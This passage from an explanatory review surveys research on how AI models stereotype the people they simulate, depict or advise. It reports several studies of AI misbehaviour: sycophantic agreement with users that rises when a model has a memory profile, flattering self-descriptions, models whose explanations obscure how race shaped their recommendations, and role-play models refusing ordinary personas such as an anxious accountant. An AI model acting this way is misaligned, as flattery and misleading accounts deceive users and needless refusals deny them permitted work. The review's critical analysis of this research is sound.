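A difference isn't necessarily a fault, since people with different lives may have different things to say about computers. The last step therefore checks what the difference consists of. The researchers find the words that are unusually common in each of the two comparison sets. Another language model turns these words, in context, into lists of numbers that reflect their meaning. Subtracting the average list for the topic words from the average list for the persona words gives a direction, which runs from talk about computers to talk about being nonbinary. Each comment gets a number for how closely it points that way, and the researchers rescale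 the average:

score = (*s* − *s<sub>topic</sub>*) / (*s<sub>persona</sub>* − *s<sub>topic</sub>*)

Here *s* is the average for the nonbinary person's comments about computers, *s<sub>topic</sub>* is the average for the unspecified person's comments about computers, and *s<sub>persona</sub>* is the average for the nonbinary person's comments when no topic is given. If these are 0.2, −0.2 and 0.3, the score is 0.4 / 0.5 = 0.8. A score of 0 means the nonbinary person's comments about computers read like the unspecified person's, and a score of 1 means they read as if the model had been given no topic. Cheng and colleagues call the score "exaggeration", though it doesn't measure whether the gap between two groups is too wide.

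One study tested GPT-4 with 15 personas. In forum comments, caricature scores were highest for nonbinary, Black, Hispanic, Middle Eastern and conservative personas, and lowest for men and women. General topics such as health produced more caricature than specific ones such as overcoming a fear of driving, perhaps because a specific topic gives the model something to write about besides the persona.

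The method misses some obvious stereotypes. GPT-4's personas of women had low scores, yet one of them was "extremely satisfied" with her new vacuum cleaner, and the other personas didn't dwell on housework like this. The method also compares GPT-4's output only with other GPT-4 output, so it can't show whether real nonbinary people bring up their identity when they discuss computers.

### How people describe themselves

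In *A Tale of Two Identities*, Narayanan Venkit, Li and colleagues (2026) compared model-written descriptions with people's own. They asked 126 Americans six questions about topics such as their average day, values and skills. GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek v2.5 then answered the same questions while posing as people with matching demographics. Some prompts gave only race, and the fullest also gave age, gender, occupation, nationality and relationship status. This produced 1,512 personas.

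To find the words that set each group apart, the researchers used a method known as *marked words*. In simplified form, the score for a word is

*z* = ln(odds of the word in group 1 / odds in group 2) / √(1/*c*<sub>1</sub> + 1/*c*<sub>2</sub>)

where *c*<sub>1</sub> and *c*<sub>2</sub> are the number of times it appears in each group's texts. Suppose "heritage" appears 50 times in 10,000 words by Asian personas and 5 times in 10,000 words by White ones. The ratio of the odds is about 10, its natural logarithm is 2.3, and dividing by √(1/50 + 1/5) gives 4.9. Anything above 1.96 counts as marked. The full method also adds background counts from all the texts, so that rare words don't get extreme scores.

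The table gives some of the most marked words, with White people as the comparison group.

| Group | Written by models | Written by people |
|---|---|---|
| Black | resilience, jazz, Atlanta, uplift | career, analytical, tech, friendly |
| Native American | elders, wisdom, ancestor, land | business, learn, festival |
| Asian | kimchi, immigrant, expectations | patient, anime, math |
| Hispanic | abuela, salsa, arroz, roots | science, God, design, technical |

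The human lists are unreliable because they come from only 21 to 28 people per group, so one keen anime fan could have put "anime" on a list. The comparison is also a little uneven, because the models' prompts began with something like "You are a 32-year-old Black woman", while nobody told the human participants to write as members of their race. A person given the models' instructions might have assumed they were supposed to write about race. But race remained prominent in the models' writing even when the prompt gave a full profile with plenty of other things to write about.

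The models also made some groups much more uniform than others. The researchers measured how much texts within a group differed in meaning. When the prompt gave only race, White personas scored 1.684, Black ones 1.388, Hispanic ones 1.190, Asian ones 1.110 and Native American ones 1.101. Real people scored between 1.857 and 1.974 in all five groups. Personas of the same race had identical prompts, so they were bound to be more alike than real people, but that doesn't explain why the White personas varied so much more than the rest.

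Across all groups, a fuller profile raised the diversity score from 1.621 to 1.713, still below the 1.910 for people. (These scores are higher than the paper's formula allows, perhaps because the researchers doubled them, but the comparisons should still hold.) Another measure, "novelty", is the difference between the variety within a group and the variety among all the texts. It was 0.314 for personas with full profiles and 0.105 for people. Despite its name, high novelty here mostly means that members of a group resemble each other more than they resemble everyone else, which is similar to over-determination.

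The models' language was also much more elaborate, with a complexity score of 1.717 against 0.656 for the participants. This result needs more caution because the length of a text may affect its score. The paper says participants had to write at least 500 words per question, but most probably wrote much less, since the whole survey took at most 30 minutes.

### Why a compliment can be a stereotype

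The models' descriptions were more positive than people's own for every racial group. On a scale from −1 to 1, one sentiment classifier scored the descriptions of Hispanic personas at 0.81 on average and those from real Hispanic participants at 0.48. Narayanan Venkit and colleagues call this *benevolent bias*.

Stereotypes can be complimentary, so a test for hostile language would not flag a description of a "vibrant" woman whose "resilience" uplifts her community. If a model describes every Black persona as resilient, its descriptions imply that all of them had hardships to overcome. That would be wrong for a persona who is a tax lawyer and had a comfortable childhood.

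The evidence of stereotyping is that the models' praise for minority groups kept returning to the same few themes. The positive tone alone isn't enough to show it, because the models' descriptions of being White were also more cheerful than those written by people.

### What a model adds when it invents the person

Researchers and companies that need thousands of simulated people often have a model write them. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Generated Persona is a Promise with a Catch*, tested how this affects the results. They started with realistic combinations of age, sex, race and state drawn from US census data. Six open models then expanded these personas in three ways: with objective details such as income and occupation, with both objective details and subjective ones such as political views and quirks, or with a free-form life story.

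In one example, the basic persona was a 32-year-old Hispanic woman in Texas. A model added Mexican ancestry, a Spanish-speaking home and a job as a financial analyst. In the free-form version, her name was Elena Moreno, and her ancestry and traditions had "deeply influenced" her upbringing.

The researchers then had models vote on behalf of these personas in the 2016, 2020 and 2024 presidential elections. With Llama 3.1 70B, the basic personas came closest to the real results. The more of each persona the model had written, the more Democratic the vote became, and with free-form life stories Kamala Harris won every state in 2024. The 2016 and 2020 simulations drifted the same way, although those results were presumably in the model's training data. Having a different model cast the votes didn't remove the problem.

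The drift went beyond elections. Personas with more model-written content more often preferred *La La Land* to *Transformers*, and an expensive, environmentally friendly car to a cheaper, more polluting one. The researchers had no human answers to compare these with, so we know the preferences changed but not which personas were more realistic.

One possible cause is the upbeat tone of the life stories, which were full of words such as "proud", "love" and "community" and mentioned few difficulties. Li and colleagues suspect that such emotional descriptions push the model toward progressive answers. A simpler possibility is that the models explicitly gave too many personas progressive politics, since some templates had a line for political views. The experiment doesn't separate these explanations.

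Adding detail to a persona helps only if the detail is true. The interviews in the digital-twin studies made simulations more accurate because they came from the people being simulated. The model generated Elena Moreno's life story from what it already assumed, so the story adds no evidence about any Texan.

### From a personality test to a whole person

A model can also invent a person's demographics from their personality. In *The Personality Trap*, Amidei, Ferreira and colleagues (2026) gave 826 completed personality questionnaires to five older models and asked them to describe the person behind each questionnaire, including gender, race, religion and politics. The questionnaire has 24 yes-or-no questions, six for each of four scales. One scale measures neuroticism and another measures *psychoticism*, a trait (not a diagnosis) that the psychologist Hans Eysenck associated with aggression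 and antisocial behaviour.

The researchers then changed the answers that count toward neuroticism or psychoticism to give the highest possible score, and left the other answers alone. The table shows how the invented populations changed.

| Share of personas | Original answers | Highest neuroticism | Highest psychoticism |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o: non-binary | 29% | 40% | 89% |
| GPT-4o: progressive | 35% | 48% | 98% |
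| Claude 3.5 Sonnet: women | 88% | 98% | 1% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet: non-binary | 3% | 1% | 97% |
| Llama 3.1 70B: men | 78% | 70% | 94% |
| Llama 3.1 70B: atheist | 2% | 1% | 80% |
| GPT-3.5: women | 91% | 91% | 89% |

Some of these shifts exaggerate a real difference. Women report more neuroticism on average, for example, but that doesn't justify making 98% of neurotic people women. Amidei and colleagues know of no research that links psychoticism to being non-binary or LGBTQ+, and they worry that the models associate these identities with disorder.

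That is possible, but the questions suggest a milder explanation. The models received the answers to individual questions, and the psychoticism scale in this short questionnaire asks mostly about convention, such as whether marriage is old-fashioned and whether it is better to follow society's rules. GPT-4o and Claude may have associated being non-binary with rejecting convention rather than with aggression. That would still be an extreme stereotype, since nearly all unconventional people aren't non-binary.

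In the original populations, one small Llama model made every person a white heterosexual man, and GPT-4o made 99% of its people white. GPT-4o had filled in all the original questionnaires, so these figures don't show how the models would treat real people's answers.

### Many personas, few people

In *The Chameleon's Limit*, Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether giving personas enough detail makes a simulated population as varied as a real one. They used 1,144 personas, each defined by 26 attributes such as age, hobbies, income and Big Five traits. Eight models answered a 44-question personality test as each persona, and the researchers compared the answers with those of 2,058 real Americans. They describe the result as *persona collapse*, in which personas with different descriptions give much the same answers.

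They treat each set of 44 answers as a point in space and measure three things. *Coverage* is the share of real people who have at least one simulated person nearby, where "nearby" depends on how close each real person's human neighbours are. *Clustering* is about 0.5 for randomly scattered points and approaches 1 when they form tight clumps. *Complexity* estimates how many independent ways the points vary. The last column of the table gives the average gap, in standard deviations, between personas told to be high on a trait and those told to be low.

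| | Coverage | Clustering | Complexity | High–low gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real people | 1.00 | 0.57 | 14.4 | – |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.80 | 0.71 | 7.3 | 4.2 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.64 | 0.70 | 5.1 | 13.7 |
| CoSER-Llama-8B | 0.16 | 0.91 | 4.6 | 4.1 |
| MiniMax-M2-Her | 0.06 | 0.50 | 22.3 | 1.1 |

CoSER-Llama-8B, a model trained for role-play, gave the neutral answer 84% of the time. MiniMax-M2-Her's answers varied a great deal, but hardly any resembled a real person's. Adding more personas didn't bring the models much closer to the human results.

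The models that followed their assigned traits most faithfully also exaggerated them most. Xiao and colleagues compare the gaps between personas with differences between human groups, which are usually 0.1 to 0.5 standard deviations. That comparison is too harsh, because a group such as women includes both introverts and extraverts, while each persona was designed to be one or the other. If real people's extraversion followed a perfect bell curve, the gap between the top and bottom thirds would be about 4.1 by the same measure. Qwen3-32B's gap of 13.7 is still far too wide, but Qwen3-4B's 4.2 looks reasonable.

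Some of the clustering may also come from the personas themselves. Each trait had only three levels (low, neutral and high), so the model had no information about the many people who fall between those levels.

The results also depended on the task. On moral dilemmas, CoSER-Llama-8B gave the most complex answers of all eight models, and a persona's politics explained at most 0.5% of the variation in any model's answers. This small effect seems to conflict with the over-determination found in simulated surveys, but the prompt included an instruction to judge each dilemma as an "impartial" observer, which may have discouraged partisan answers.

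When the personas introduced themselves in writing, 86% of the texts mentioned their country, 57% their politics, 30% their age and 23% their social class. The paper also reports 89% for gender, but that figure may be too high because the keywords for men include "he" followed by a space, which would also match the end of "the".

Sometimes a model refused to play the person at all. One refused to play an accountant who had no education and was neurotic and disagreeable. The lack of education is a fair objection, but the model also objected that such a personality suggested "emotional volatility that might not align with a stable accounting career", even though accountants can be anxious and rude. HER-32B, another role-play model, sometimes refused to portray someone with an intellectual disability because this could be stereotypical. Xiao and colleagues give only examples, so we don't know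 how common these refusals are. They also didn't test any GPT, Claude or Gemini model.

### Who appears when the prompt says "a person"

Early audits of image generators mostly found too many white men. *The Digital Mirror* (2025) describes a test of nine generators in which the vast majority of doctors, lawyers, engineers and scientists were men. According to *Generating the Modal Worker* (2025), other audits found that images of surgeons disproportionately showed white men, and that Midjourney and DALL-E drew mostly men when asked for a "genius".

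Newer image generators still default strongly to one gender, but not always the same one. Balestri (2026), in *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People*, generated 3,200 images from four prompts, including "a person" and "someone". Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Image drew women 94% of the time, and OpenAI's GPT Image 1.5 drew men 71% of the time. Small changes in wording had a large effect on the OpenAI model, which drew men 99% of the time for "a human being" but only 28% of the time for "someone". The female default in Google's model may be an over-correction of an older male default, but the study can't establish that.

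Google's and OpenAI's models both drew white people about 96% of the time. The average age of the people they drew was 27 for Google's and 32 for OpenAI's. Software judged age, race and gender from the faces, so the exact figures are uncertain. But human raters saw a similar pattern in *Erasing 'Ugly' from the Internet* (2025), a study of beauty in generated images. They placed 86.5% of the images in the lighter half of a six-point skin-tone scale and judged 74% of the people to be between 18 and 34.

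In *Newer Is Not Fairer*, Gupta and Brown (2026) compared 8,000 images from four generations of Stable Diffusion, an open image generator, with US workforce statistics. Across 20 occupations, the models underrepresented women by an average of 20 to 46 percentage points. Women make up 48% of US scientists, but 82–99% of the scientists pictured were men.

The models also drew 80–92% of cleaners as men, although women are 46% of cleaners and few people think of cleaning as a man's job. A general tendency to draw men explains that result better than occupational stereotyping does. Gupta and Brown also tried OpenAI's GPT-image-1 on five occupations, and it seemed slightly less biased, but the test was too small to show much about current commercial generators.

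### Chalets, pyramids and kangaroos

Some national stereotypes in pictures begin as text. Commercial systems often use a language model to rewrite the user's prompt before generating an image, and people using the ordinary web interface don't see the new version. In *Prompt Revision as a Source of Cultural Bias in Text-to-Image Systems*, Urman, Lichtenegger and colleagues (2026) collected these rewrites from DALL-E 3, Imagen 4 and GPT-Image-1.5. They used 280 everyday prompts, such as "a living room", first without a country and then with one, in 31 combinations of language and place.

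Naming the United States changed the rewritten prompts least, so American scenes were closest to the systems' default. To measure flattening, the researchers found the words that each system added unusually often for a place, then checked how widely it used them. For Switzerland and Finland, at least one of the ten most distinctive words typically appeared in 77–96% of the prompts, whatever the subject, so the worst flattening wasn't confined to poor or non-Western countries. The systems added snow and birch trees for Finland even in prompts about politics or advertising. They added chalets and fondue for Switzerland, pyramids and sphinxes for Egypt, and sombreros and cacti for Mexico.

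The rewriting might do no harm if the image generator would have drawn chalets anyway, so Urman and colleagues gave both the original and the rewritten prompts to two open image generators that don't rewrite prompts. With the rewritten prompts, Australian scenes gained kangaroos and the outback, and British ones gained pubs and cobblestones. India was a partial exception, because the generators drew bindis and dhotis even from the original prompts.

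This is good evidence that rewriting prompts adds stereotypes, though the main test covered only four English-speaking countries. Stereotypes also come from other sources, since across all the countries only 33–46% of the distinctive things in the commercial systems' pictures were also distinctive in the rewritten prompts.

The language of the prompt can have a similar effect even when nobody names a country. In *SoS* (2026), Stable Diffusion put trees in more than 68% of the images it made from prompts written in Finnish, often in snowy forests. A check against a published list of stereotypes missed this because the only visual stereotype the list included for Finns was the sauna.

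People don't always object to stereotyped pictures of their own country. In *Back to the Communities* (2025), Ugandan evaluators found many images demeaning, partly because they showed poor, rural scenes even when the prompt asked for Kampala, the capital. Swiss evaluators also recognised stereotypes but were happier with them, because they matched the idealised image that Switzerland advertises to tourists. The one Swiss German in the group, though, marked down the pictures that put Swiss people in Bavarian lederhosen.

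### Personality and chat histories

Much less evidence exists on how image generators draw personality. *Investigating Social Bias in Narrative Image Generation* (2026) found that a "creative person" repeatedly appeared in colourful or hippie-like clothes, often with a laptop or a light bulb, and sometimes as the only brightly coloured figure in a grey scene. These details are a visual version of the marked words in written personas. Researchers have also begun to study whether characters keep a consistent personality across a picture story, as in *Trait Collapse in Text-to-Image Generation* (2026), but that is a different question from whether the pictures resemble real people with those traits.

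No one appears to have systematically studied the pictures that chatbots make from users' chat histories, even though millions of people shared such pictures in February 2026. The closest research, by Dash and colleagues, examined ChatGPT's written notes about its users but not images. Otherwise there are only individual trials, such as Tom's Guide's *I asked ChatGPT to create images based on what it knows*, in which a journalist had ChatGPT name and illustrate three things the journalist might not know about themselves. Nobody has measured how often the details in such pictures come from the person's conversations and how often the model fills them in based on the person's job.

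## What does it do to the people described?

People may read a portrait of themselves and believe it, or they may never see it but get different answers from a chatbot because of it. Researchers know much more about the second effect than the first.

### Why people accept descriptions of themselves

In 1948 the psychologist Bertram Forer gave 39 students a personality test and promised each a short description based on the results. A week later, the students rated how well the descriptions fitted them. The average rating was 4.30 on a scale from 0 to 5. Forer then revealed that everyone had received the same description, which included the sentence "You have a tendency to be critical of yourself." He had assembled it from a newsstand astrology book.

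Psychologists call this the *Barnum effect*, after the showman P. T. Barnum. People accept a vague description that would fit almost anyone as a portrait of themselves. The students may have been right to accept each sentence, since most people do criticise themselves, but they were wrong to think the description captured something individual. A caricature is almost the opposite, because it makes specific claims that may not fit. But the Barnum effect also makes caricatures harder to catch, because a feeling of recognition is weak evidence that a portrait is accurate.

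The effect is stronger when people think someone wrote the description for them, when they trust the source, and when the content is mostly flattering. *Personality assessment usage and mental health among Chinese adolescents* notes that popular tests such as the Myers-Briggs have features like these. A chatbot's description of a user "based on everything you know about me" probably has them too.

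In a master's thesis, *The Power of Perception in Human-AI Interaction*, Lee (2024) tested how much flattery matters when the source is supposedly an AI. The 238 participants answered questionnaires about astrology and personality and played a simulated investment game. They then read predictions about their future investing that supposedly came from an AI, from astrology and from personality psychology, though Lee had made them all up. Half got positive predictions and half got negative ones. Those who got positive predictions rated them as significantly more valid, personalized, reliable and useful.

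People who believed the AI's predictions also tended to believe the astrological ones, perhaps partly because some people give everything high ratings. A more reflective style of thinking made no clear difference. People who thought they had played the game well had some reason to doubt a negative prediction. But Lee assigned positive and negative predictions at random, so the experiment is fairly good evidence that people judge an AI's claims about them partly by how pleasant the claims are.

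### Do people change their view of themselves?

Believing a description for a few minutes is different from changing one's self-image. *Mimetic Alignment with ASPECT* (Shang, Cutrell and colleagues, 2026) provides the closest evidence on self-image. The study used OpenAI's o1 model to describe how 20 people at one organisation communicate, based on data such as meeting transcripts and group chats. The participants first rated themselves on 92 statements, such as "I always have a lot to say", then saw the model's ratings next to their own, with excerpts from their conversations as evidence.

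The excerpts helped participants find mistakes in the model's portrait, but also led them to revise their ratings of themselves. The revised ratings may be more accurate, since a transcript can show people that they talk more than they thought. But the study had no comparison group that reconsidered its answers without seeing the model's ratings, so we can't tell how much of the change came from the evidence, from a second look at the questions, or from deference to the model.

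Deference to the model would be a problem because it consistently rated people higher on socially desirable traits than they rated themselves. If models tend to flatter, and people check flattering claims least carefully, users are most likely to miss the most common errors. The system also gave a low rating by default when it found no evidence of a behaviour, so someone who only jokes over lunch could be rated humourless.

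People don't accept every flattering text, though. In *Rewriting the Self* (2026), participants compared their own thoughts with an AI's more positive versions, a technique borrowed from therapy. On a five-point scale, they rated the AI's versions 1.29 points lower than their own for how well they fit their current selves, but 0.61 points higher for how well they fit the selves they aspired to be. Many toned down language that was too positive or assertive. They may have been harder to persuade than Lee's participants because they could compare the AI's words with their own.

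There is hardly any experimental evidence on whether an AI's description of people changes how they later behave. Lee's thesis proposes an experiment on self-fulfilling prophecies, in which people would read predictions about their investing and then invest, but it reports no results. *Techno-emotional projection in human–GenAI relationships* argues that people with low self-esteem may build a chatbot's praise into their self-image, which is plausible but theoretical. A teenager whom a chatbot repeatedly calls an introvert might start turning down invitations or might ignore the label, and nobody yet knows which is more common.

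### Agreeing with users and echoing them

A chatbot can also please users without describing them, by agreeing with them excessively or imitating their views. This is called *sycophancy*, and Jain, Park and colleagues (2026) distinguish two forms of it in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*. In *agreement sycophancy*, the model protects the user's good opinion of themselves, for example by telling a man that he was right to skip his sister's graduation. In *perspective sycophancy*, it presents a subject from the user's point of view. A libertarian who asks about health care might get an explanation centred on competition and choice, even if the model never says that libertarians are right.

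The researchers had 38 American students use a chatbot for two weeks, asking an average of 90 questions each. They then asked five models for advice on ten personal conflicts, adapted from posts on a Reddit forum where readers had judged the writer to be in the wrong. An answer counted as sycophantic if it didn't hint that the user had done anything wrong. GPT-4o made these judgements and agreed with the majority of three human raters 81.5% of the time.

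The models answered with no information about the student, with the student's past conversations, or with a memory profile that a model had distilled from those conversations. The table gives the percentage of sycophantic answers without any information and the estimated change, in percentage points, when the models had the conversations or the profile.

| Model | No information | With conversations | With memory profile |
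|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 | +33 |
| GPT-5.1 | 41% | no clear change | no clear change |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 | no clear change |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 | +16 |

Gemini sided with the user in about three quarters of cases when given a memory profile, up from less than a third. But the profiles, unlike the conversations, came with an instruction to personalize the answer, which may have caused much of the increase. The researchers also couldn't test the memory features of commercial chatbots, which may work differently from the profiles in the study.

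Some of the increase in sycophancy had nothing to do with the user. When the researchers replaced the students' conversations with unrelated model-written ones of the same length, sycophancy still rose by 5 points for GPT-4.1 Mini, 9 for Gemini and 15 for Llama. Llama's figures are the least reliable, because the researchers had to exclude many long conversations that made it write nonsense.

For perspective sycophancy, the students rated how similar explanations of ten political topics were to their own views, on a four-point scale from very dissimilar to very similar. The test covered only Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1 Mini. Adding the conversations made no clear difference on average, but explanations were closer to the students' views when the model had guessed those views well. Explanations from a model with a very accurate guess scored higher than those from a model that had made no guess,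 by about 0.40 points for Claude and 0.24 for GPT-4.1 Mini. The same students judged both the guess and the explanation, so some of this link could come from students who rated both generously.

The two forms need different safeguards because a model can flatter someone it knows nothing about, but it has to form a picture of the user before it can echo their politics. Neither form clearly depended on the students' gender or politics, though a study of 38 people would have missed all but large differences. Mirroring is also a different error from stereotyping, because the model repeats the user's own opinions rather than attributing their group's opinions to them.

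### The same question under another name

Unequal treatment is easier to measure, because researchers can change who seems to be asking while keeping the question the same. OpenAI did this on a large scale in *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues, 2024), taking the opening messages of real ChatGPT conversations and generating new answers with different first names in the chatbot's memory. The study covered six OpenAI models and 66 common tasks, from writing a CV to recommending restaurants.

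In one example, a user asked ChatGPT for five simple projects for "ece", which can mean early childhood education or electrical and computer engineering. ChatGPT nearly always suggested engineering projects when the name in its memory was Anthony, but only about half the time when it was Ashley. The difference disappeared when the user asked for "some" projects instead of "5", so a single example is weak evidence of a model's general behaviour.

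The researchers therefore had another language model compare huge numbers of answers in pairs and judge whether each pair reinforced a harmful stereotype. They subtracted the pairs that went against the stereotype, because random variation produces both kinds. For gender, the net rate was below 0.1% in answers to ordinary English messages. It was highest for open-ended tasks, especially writing a story, where it exceeded 2% for the old GPT-3.5 Turbo. All the other models stayed below 1% on every task. The researchers found no significant difference in the quality of answers by gender or race.

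Ratings of racial stereotypes were generally lower still, with restaurant recommendations as one exception. But the model's judgements matched human raters' less well for race than for gender. Outsiders also can't repeat the study, because the conversations are private.

Harmful stereotypes were about 3 to 12 times more common in OpenAI's models before the final stage of post-training. Occhipinti and colleagues found that tuned models exaggerate the differences between groups, which seems to conflict with this result, but they tested a different task. They asked models to answer as a woman or a Black person, while OpenAI's models only had to help someone with a particular name. Developers have put far more effort into getting models to treat users equally than into getting them to impersonate people accurately.

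Newer models may still treat people differently in some ways, as GPT-5.2 did with its salary recommendations in the test by Tonneau and colleagues.

### When a profile gets in the way

A full profile reveals more about a user than a saved name does. In *The Personalization Trap*, Fang, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested whether user profiles affect how well 15 models understand emotions. In one question, Kevin unexpectedly learns that he will be promoted, and the model must say what he is most likely to feel. The correct answer is joy, regardless of the user's own life. The researchers removed nine questions whose answers human raters thought might reasonably depend on the user.

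Each of the 30 user profiles had two versions. The advantaged version described a user with money, good connections and other privileges, while the disadvantaged version described the user with fewer resources and more obstacles. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for some of the models.

| Model | No profile | Advantaged | Disadvantaged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 90.9 | 80.1 | 77.4 |
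| DeepSeek-R1 | 84.9 | 81.6 | 76.6 |
| Llama 3.2 90B | 84.9 | 64.9 | 62.2 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 78.6 | 76.0 | 70.8 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 63.6 | 69.9 | 69.5 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 63.6 | 58.7 | 65.6 |

Six of the 15 models did significantly better for advantaged users, by 1.3 to 5.2 points. One model did significantly better for disadvantaged users, by 6.9 points, the largest gap. Fang and colleagues conclude that personalization can build social hierarchies into a model's reasoning. Their results support this for several strong models, but not as a general rule.

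For some models, adding any user profile lowered scores more than the kind of profile did. Llama 3.2 lost about 20 points even for advantaged users, and the gap between the two kinds of user was under 3 points. The researchers read the models' reasoning on questions they got wrong and found that most had worked the user's profile into a question about someone else. The test had only 33 questions left, so each is worth 3 points and the pattern matters more than the exact figures.

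The direction of the bias also varied in a second experiment, which combined gender, age, religion and ethnicity. DeepSeek-R1 did better for Christian users than for Muslim ones, while the small model Qwen3 4B did much better for Muslim and non-binary users. In a test of emotional advice, Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave significantly worse help to women and non-binary people than to men.

Real accounts change a chatbot's answers, as these artificial profiles do. For *The Inadequacy of Offline LLM Evaluations* (Wang, Ho and Koyejo, 2025), 800 ChatGPT and Gemini users pasted the same 13 questions into their own accounts. When the researchers asked for company recommendations directly, without an account, the answers included Tesla 93% of the time, compared with 35% in users' accounts. Answers to two medical exam questions also varied more in users' accounts.

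Variety is welcome in a list of companies but not in the answer to an exam question. The study doesn't establish that memory caused all the variation, since a commercial chatbot may have hidden instructions and tools that a direct request lacks. But it suggests that tests without an account can miss much of what users experience.

### Blue websites for men

Personal information can also shape AI output that users are unlikely to compare with anyone else's. In *Biased or Personalized?*, Entezami and Endres (2026) had GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3.2 build 800 websites, half of them personal sites and half online shops. The prompts differed only in the user's name and age, such as Emily, 24, or Robert, 71.

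The stereotypes in DeepSeek's personal sites were very consistent. In a sample of 60, every older man had woodworking among his skills and every older woman had knitting or crochet, and no one else had any of these skills. Dark blue appeared on 29 of 30 sites for men and 6 of 30 for women. GPT-4.1 showed similar patterns, though less uniformly. It listed web development as a skill for 9 of 15 young men and 2 of 15 young women, and web design for 8 of the young women and none of the young men.

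This was partly due to the prompt, which was for a site about "my hobbies, skills, and activities" but didn't include any. The models had to either invent some or leave blanks for the user to fill in, and blanks would have been better.

The prompt is a less plausible explanation for the differences in the code. DeepSeek's shops for men averaged 5.5 files, compared with 4.3 for women. GPT-4.1 wrote shorter personal sites for older users, but DeepSeek wrote larger shops for them. The researchers didn't test whether any of the code worked better, and more files can mean better organisation or needless complexity. The results are therefore evidence that the models treated groups differently, but not that they treated any group worse.

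Entezami and Endres also watched 20 people build personal sites with their own ChatGPT accounts. Thirteen said ChatGPT had personalized the result, and all of them pointed to the content, not the design or the code. The study had no unpersonalized versions of the sites for comparison, so we can't tell whether they had overlooked a bias. But seven of the ten people who hadn't planned their sites beforehand kept the first layout ChatGPT gave them, and a stereotyped design could easily survive in the same way.

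### When the answers barely differ

Some tests find almost no unequal treatment. *Fairness Evaluation of Large Language Models in Academic Library Reference Services* (Wang, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) tested how six models answered emails to a university library. The emails asked for articles on a subject, the origin of a sports team's name, or a city's population in two different years. Each included the sender's name and role, such as undergraduate or member of staff.

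The researchers then trained classifiers to guess the email sender's race or sex from the wording of the reply. If the replies don't differ between groups, the guesses should be no better than chance. For race, with six categories, chance is 16.7%, and the only result significantly above it was 18.6%, for Llama 3.1 8B. For sex, chance is 50%, and the only result significantly above it was 55%, for the same model. It used "dear" in 66% of replies to women and 48% of replies to men.

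This compares well with human librarians, who in an earlier study gave less complete and less courteous replies to people with African American or Arab-sounding names.

The result for race is weaker than it looks, however. The researchers chose first names without regard to race, so only the surname could signal it, and many surnames are common among several racial groups. A model may have treated the groups alike because it couldn't tell them apart. First names usually indicate sex, so the result for sex is more convincing. The classifiers also used only the 60 to 120 most representative words in the replies, so they could have missed differences in accuracy.

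The same method easily detected the sender's role, which the emails stated outright. One classifier identified it 54% of the time for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The models used the word "research" more with faculty than with undergraduates, for example. This difference may be helpful, though an undergraduate with a serious research question might prefer the faculty version.

These replies probably differ from the websites largely because the tasks differ. A question about a city's population leaves little room for assumptions about the person asking, but a request to invent someone's hobbies leaves plenty. OpenAI's results for stories also fit this pattern. But a question with a fixed answer doesn't guarantee equal treatment, since profiles changed the models' answers even about Kevin.

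### When adapting is a benefit

It is sometimes fairer to treat people differently. A Muslim user who asks for a diet plan may well want halal food, and a Black student may want to hear about historically Black colleges. The participants in the website study disagreed about personalization in general, but they tended to like it when it saved them effort on the task at hand. One was pleased that ChatGPT already knew her professional skills from earlier work on her CV. Participants disliked it when details from unrelated conversations kept coming back.

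Kantharuban, Milbauer and colleagues (2024), in *Stereotype or Personalization?*, tested whether models respond differently when users state their identity on purpose than when they reveal it unintentionally. They had seven models recommend American universities and neighbourhoods. Some prompts included a statement such as "keep in mind, I am Black". Others only mentioned something associated with a racial group, such as an organisation the user volunteered for, or were written in a dialect.

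The researchers scored each answer by the average share of people of the user's race in the recommended places. If a model suggests three neighbourhoods that are 20%, 50% and 80% Black, a Black user's score is 50%. Explicit statements of race raised the score the most. Mentions of associated organisations and activities raised it less but still significantly, and dialect had little effect. The models adapted their recommendations even when users hadn't indicated that they wanted this.

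When users didn't mention their race, the models defaulted to recommendations that suited white users. White users therefore got much the same recommendations whether or not they mentioned their race, while everyone else had to reveal more about themselves to get recommendations that matched their group equally well. Even when they did, a model could caricature what they wanted. The neighbourhoods that Llama 3.1 70B recommended to Black users were home to 7.8% of the Black population of the cities in the test, compared with over half for Gemini 1.5 Pro.

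The models' explanations were also unreliable. When the researchers asked whether race had influenced the recommendations, the replies obscured its effect. Kantharuban and colleagues argue that chatbots should disclose such influence. Disclosure would help users correct wrong assumptions, but it wouldn't make the models' assumptions more accurate.

Changing the user's identity and comparing the answers is a good start, but it detects both useful adaptation and bias. To tell them apart, we also have to ask whether the identity is relevant to a good answer. It has no bearing on what Kevin feels, so any change there is an error. For a diet plan or a choice of college, where identity is relevant, we can apply the earlier test for stereotyping, which is whether the model drops its assumption when the user turns out to be different. A model that recommends halal food to a Muslim who has mentioned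 enjoying bacon fails that test.

*CCBENCH* (Varadarajan, Yerukola and colleagues, 2026) is a test of this kind for health advice. It uses 60 simulated users from six cultural backgrounds, including Afghan, Maori and Vietnamese. Two users with the same background could differ in which of its customs they followed. For instance, one might defer to elders on medical decisions, while another preferred to decide alone. The users revealed these preferences in 18 earlier conversations without naming their culture, and five models then answered 52 health questions for each user.

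The *follow rate* is how often a model accommodated customs that the user kept, and the *avoid rate* is how often it respected a user's preference not to follow a custom. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the two:

score = 2 × follow rate × avoid rate / (follow rate + avoid rate)

The score is low if either rate is low, so a model can't do well by applying a culture's customs to everyone or to no one. Given the earlier conversations, GPT-5.2 had a follow rate of 6.5% and an avoid rate of 51.7%, for a score of about 0.12. When the researchers told it directly which customs the user kept, the follow rate rose to only 22.2%.

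The low follow rates may exaggerate the problem. A language model wrote the checklists of what each answer should include, and another doctor might reasonably leave some of those things out. The automatic scoring agreed with two human raters 62% and 64% of the time, though the humans agreed with each other only 74% of the time.

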